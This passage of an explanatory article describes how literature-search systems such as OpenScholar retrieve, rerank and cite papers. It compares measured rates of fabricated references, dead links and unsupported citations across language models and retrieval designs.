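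2. **Search.** The system turns the question into a vector too and retrieves the 100 closest passages. It adds abstracts from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar and papers from a web search limited to academic sites.
3. **Reranking.** Another model reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. This takes more work than comparing ready-made vectors, so the system does it only for passages that the search has found. It also favours papers with many citations, and it keeps at most three passages from any one paper.
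4. **Draft.** A language model writes an answer from the best passages, usually ten for a question that needs several papers. After a claim, it gives the number of the passage that supports it.
5. **Self-criticism.** The same model writes up to three comments on its draft. If a comment points out that something is missing, the system searches again. The model then revises the answer, one comment at a time.
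6. **Citation check.** The model looks for claims that need a reference and don't have one, and adds references from the retrieved passages.

Any capable language model can do the writing. Asai and colleagues used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and a specialised model based on Llama 3.1 8B. To train the specialised model, they ran Llama 3.1 70B through the same steps, kept its better answers and comments, and mixed these with other scientific and general examples. The self-criticism step didn't always help. When Llama 3.1 70B compared first drafts with final answers, it rated the first draft higher about 20% of the time, because revision had made the answer repetitive or had changed too much.

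### Why the references exist

Asai and colleagues also asked ordinary models to answer from memory and list the papers they relied on. The table shows the share of those papers that didn't exist.

| | Computer science | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, from memory | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| OpenScholar with the specialised 8B model | 0% | 0% |

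(The abstract gives a range of 78–90%, which is lower than the biomedical figures here.)

The zeros follow from the design. The model writes only a passage number, and the software links that number to a paper in the database. A nonexistent paper has no text to split into passages, so it can't enter the database. This works without any improvement in the model's memory or honesty.

No single percentage describes how often GPT-4o invents references. Its rates here are much higher than the 19.9% that Linardon and colleagues found for the same family of models, probably because the questions differed. A model writing a review of depression can choose among thousands of papers and cite those it remembers best, while Asai and colleagues' experts wrote detailed research questions, many of them about recent work.

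Search prevents fabricated references only if the software copies the reference from a record. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* examined web addresses cited by ten commercial systems with access to search. It classified between 3.0% and 13.3% of addresses as hallucinated, meaning that the page didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had no copy. The paper describes these estimates as conservative, but they could be too high because a real page that no longer loads and was never archived would also count as hallucinated.

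Google's deep research agent, which searches many times before writing a long report, had the highest rate and cited 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's agent cited 41 and had a rate of 3.5%, so repeated searching doesn't have to cause invention. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had rates of 5.4–8.8%. None of their dead links had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models sometimes made up an address instead of copying one from the search results.

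Giving models a tool to test each link cut the share that didn't work from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, many of them behind paywalls or bot blocks. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

### Separating search from special training

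To compare systems, Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, a collection of nearly 3,000 research questions written by experts, along with three existing question sets. For 100 computer science questions, experts also listed what a good answer should contain. An OpenAI model gave each answer a "correctness" score, based 60% on the listed content and 40% on general qualities such as length and use of citations. The score therefore partly rewards a system just for including citations.

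There is also a citation score, an F1 score that combines recall (the share of claims with citations that support them) and precision (the share of citations that are relevant and necessary). The table gives correctness first and the citation score second, both out of 100.

| Model | From memory | With retrieved passages | All OpenScholar steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 / 0.0 | 46.7 / 26.1 | 49.4 / 42.3 |
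| Specialised 8B model | – | – | 51.3 / 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9 / 0.0 | 48.5 / 24.5 | 52.5 / 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 / 0.1 | 52.4 / 31.1 | 57.7 / 39.5 |

The 8B rows show roughly how much each step contributed. Supplying retrieved passages raised the citation score by 26 points, the remaining OpenScholar steps added 16, and special training added less than 6. The gains in correctness were smaller, but the steps ranked in the same order. The general and specially trained 8B models used the same database, so the last step is a fairly clean comparison between them.

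Reranking mattered most among the individual steps. Without it, the specialised model's citation score fell from 47.9 to 28.2 and GPT-4o's from 39.5 to 22.9. Removing self-criticism lowered GPT-4o's score to 31.0 but slightly raised the specialised model's, to 50.2.

With all the steps in place, the small specialised model cited better than GPT-4o but gave less complete answers. Systems can reach that standard of citation without special training, though. Llama 3.1 70B came close with no extra training, and PaperQA2, another literature-search system built on GPT-4o, scored 48.0. The training clearly improved the small model's use of long inputs. Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B got worse when it had more than ten passages to read, and its citation score eventually dropped to about 10, while the specialised version stayed at around 40.

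Search doesn't improve every answer. On QASA, a set of questions about individual computer science papers, GPT-4o scored 21.2 from memory and 18.3 with retrieved passages. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can lose marks. But Kim and colleagues also found that search had a less consistent effect on medical hallucinations than step-by-step reasoning did.

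### What the experts preferred

Asai and colleagues also had 16 scientists compare the systems' answers with answers from other experts, who had spent about an hour writing each one. The 108 questions covered computer science, physics and biomedicine.

| | Preferred to the human answer | Tie | Human answer preferred | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 69.7% |
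| OpenScholar, specialised 8B model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 72.1% |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 80.0% |

Length may explain part of OpenScholar's success. In the journal version, its answers averaged 1,447 or 706 words, depending on the model, compared with 424 for the human-written ones, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. In a 50-question test reported in the preprint, GPT-4o shortened its OpenScholar answers to about 333 words, and the experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases.

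These ratings are weak evidence about fabrication. In 59 written explanations the team analysed, experts mentioned coverage in 29% and citations in only 9%. They rated nearly 70% of GPT-4o's answers from memory as useful, although the model invented most of its references in the computer science and biomedicine tests. Experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, which left little time to look up papers.

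### Real papers that do not support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* lists three questions a reader can ask about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Copying references from a database settles only the first question.

SourceCheckup, an automated system, examines the second by comparing statements in medical answers with the sources they cite. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven models on 800 questions, with 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answers. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers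 contained at least one.

An unsupported statement may still be true. The model may have remembered a true fact and attached the nearest source, stretched a finding beyond what the source says, or fabricated the claim and cited a real source for it. SourceCheckup's figures don't separate these cases, so the 30% is not a fabrication rate. All three are harder to catch than an invented paper, because the link works and readers have to read the source to find the problem.

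OpenScholar has this weakness too, as its citation scores of 40–48 suggest. Those scores don't mean that more than half of its citations were wrong, because the scoring works sentence by sentence. It penalises a sentence whose support comes from a citation in the next one, and it also marks down unnecessary citations. But OpenScholar invented no papers and still scored below 50, which shows how much can be wrong with citations even when every cited paper exists.

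Some errors are visible only to people who know the research well. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a question-answering system with retrieval and had scientists judge its answers about their own papers. From 68 questions and answers, they identified 20 kinds of error in seven categories, including invented technical terms, fabricated citations and failures to combine several papers correctly.

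A scientist asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it. The answer described a real test and said that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. The scientist judged it accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main early test, and also noticed a mistake about the order of events. A developer of the system, reading the same answer, noted only that it lacked detail. Checking each sentence against a source might well have missed the problem.

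The team then tried the list of errors with ten more scientists. The scientists readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers on their own, but the list seemed to help them find subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked. The study was small and qualitative, so it shows what kinds of errors occur with retrieval but not how common they are.

A system can also cite papers that are real and relevant but miss better ones. Experts who evaluated OpenScholar sometimes found the papers it chose outdated or unrepresentative. In *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review*, Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues (2024) measured how well search could recover the papers that human authors had cited. They had a model turn each new paper's abstract into keywords, searched for earlier work and took the top 100 results. Even the best combination of methods found less than 10% of the papers in the reference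 lists. This figure probably understates how well the search performed, because authors choose among many suitable papers and an abstract reveals only part of what a paper is about.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that models could invent references while writing from retrieved abstracts. They reduced hallucinated references by 18–26% compared with simpler methods by having the model first plan which paper to cite in each sentence. Like OpenScholar's numbered passages, the plan ties each citation to a particular document before the model writes the sentence.

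### Training a model to remember its sources

Taylor and colleagues hoped that Galactica would make such searches unnecessary by citing from memory. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) returned to this idea in *Cite Pretrain* with different training. They continued pretraining small Qwen models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, arXiv papers and invented documents, then taught them to answer questions and name the documents that supported each answer.

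The simplest method was to put each document's title at the end of its text. The more ambitious one, Active Indexing, added exercises that other models had written. Some named a document and asked about its contents, which trains the model to recall facts from a given source. Others combined passages from several documents into an answer with citations, which trains it to identify where a fact came from. The table shows the share of correct citations for the model with 7 billion weights and for GPT-4.1, which was given only a few worked examples.

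| Where the answers come from | Titles at the end | With exercises | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| arXiv papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | – |

GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for its answers to the arXiv questions but got none of the citations right. Knowing a finding evidently doesn't mean knowing which paper reported it. The test was strict, accepting only the paper each question was based on, even if others said the same. Wikipedia articles were easier to cite, perhaps because their titles are usually just the names of their subjects, which a model can guess.

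Repeating a curated corpus can teach a model to recognise a document without teaching it to cite that document for a fact. In a test on the invented documents, a model given a document's full text named it 27.0% of the time before extra repetition and 74.6% after. But when the model had only a question and its own answer to go on, its success rate fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the exercises, the rates were 95.2% and 54.2%, respectively.

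Huang and colleagues' models could not invent titles because the software let them choose only from those in the corpus, a restriction GPT-4.1 did not have. As with Galactica's letter-and-digit identifiers, Huang and colleagues' models cited real but wrong documents. Even with the exercises, about two thirds or more of the citations were incorrect by the study's standard.

The team also found that search worked better than citing from memory when the search was good, and worse when it was poor. Systems that used both generally did best. Answering with retrieved documents took about 130 times as much input text per question as answering from memory.

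Cite Pretrain returns to Galactica's aim, but mainly as a backup for search. A database can add a new paper as soon as it appears, whereas a model has to train on it. The exercises were also about seven times as long as the original text. Huang and colleagues generated 2.75 billion tokens of them for a corpus of 390 million. At the same ratio, Galactica's corpus of 106 billion tokens would need nearly 750 billion tokens of exercises, and the model would have to choose among tens of millions of titles.
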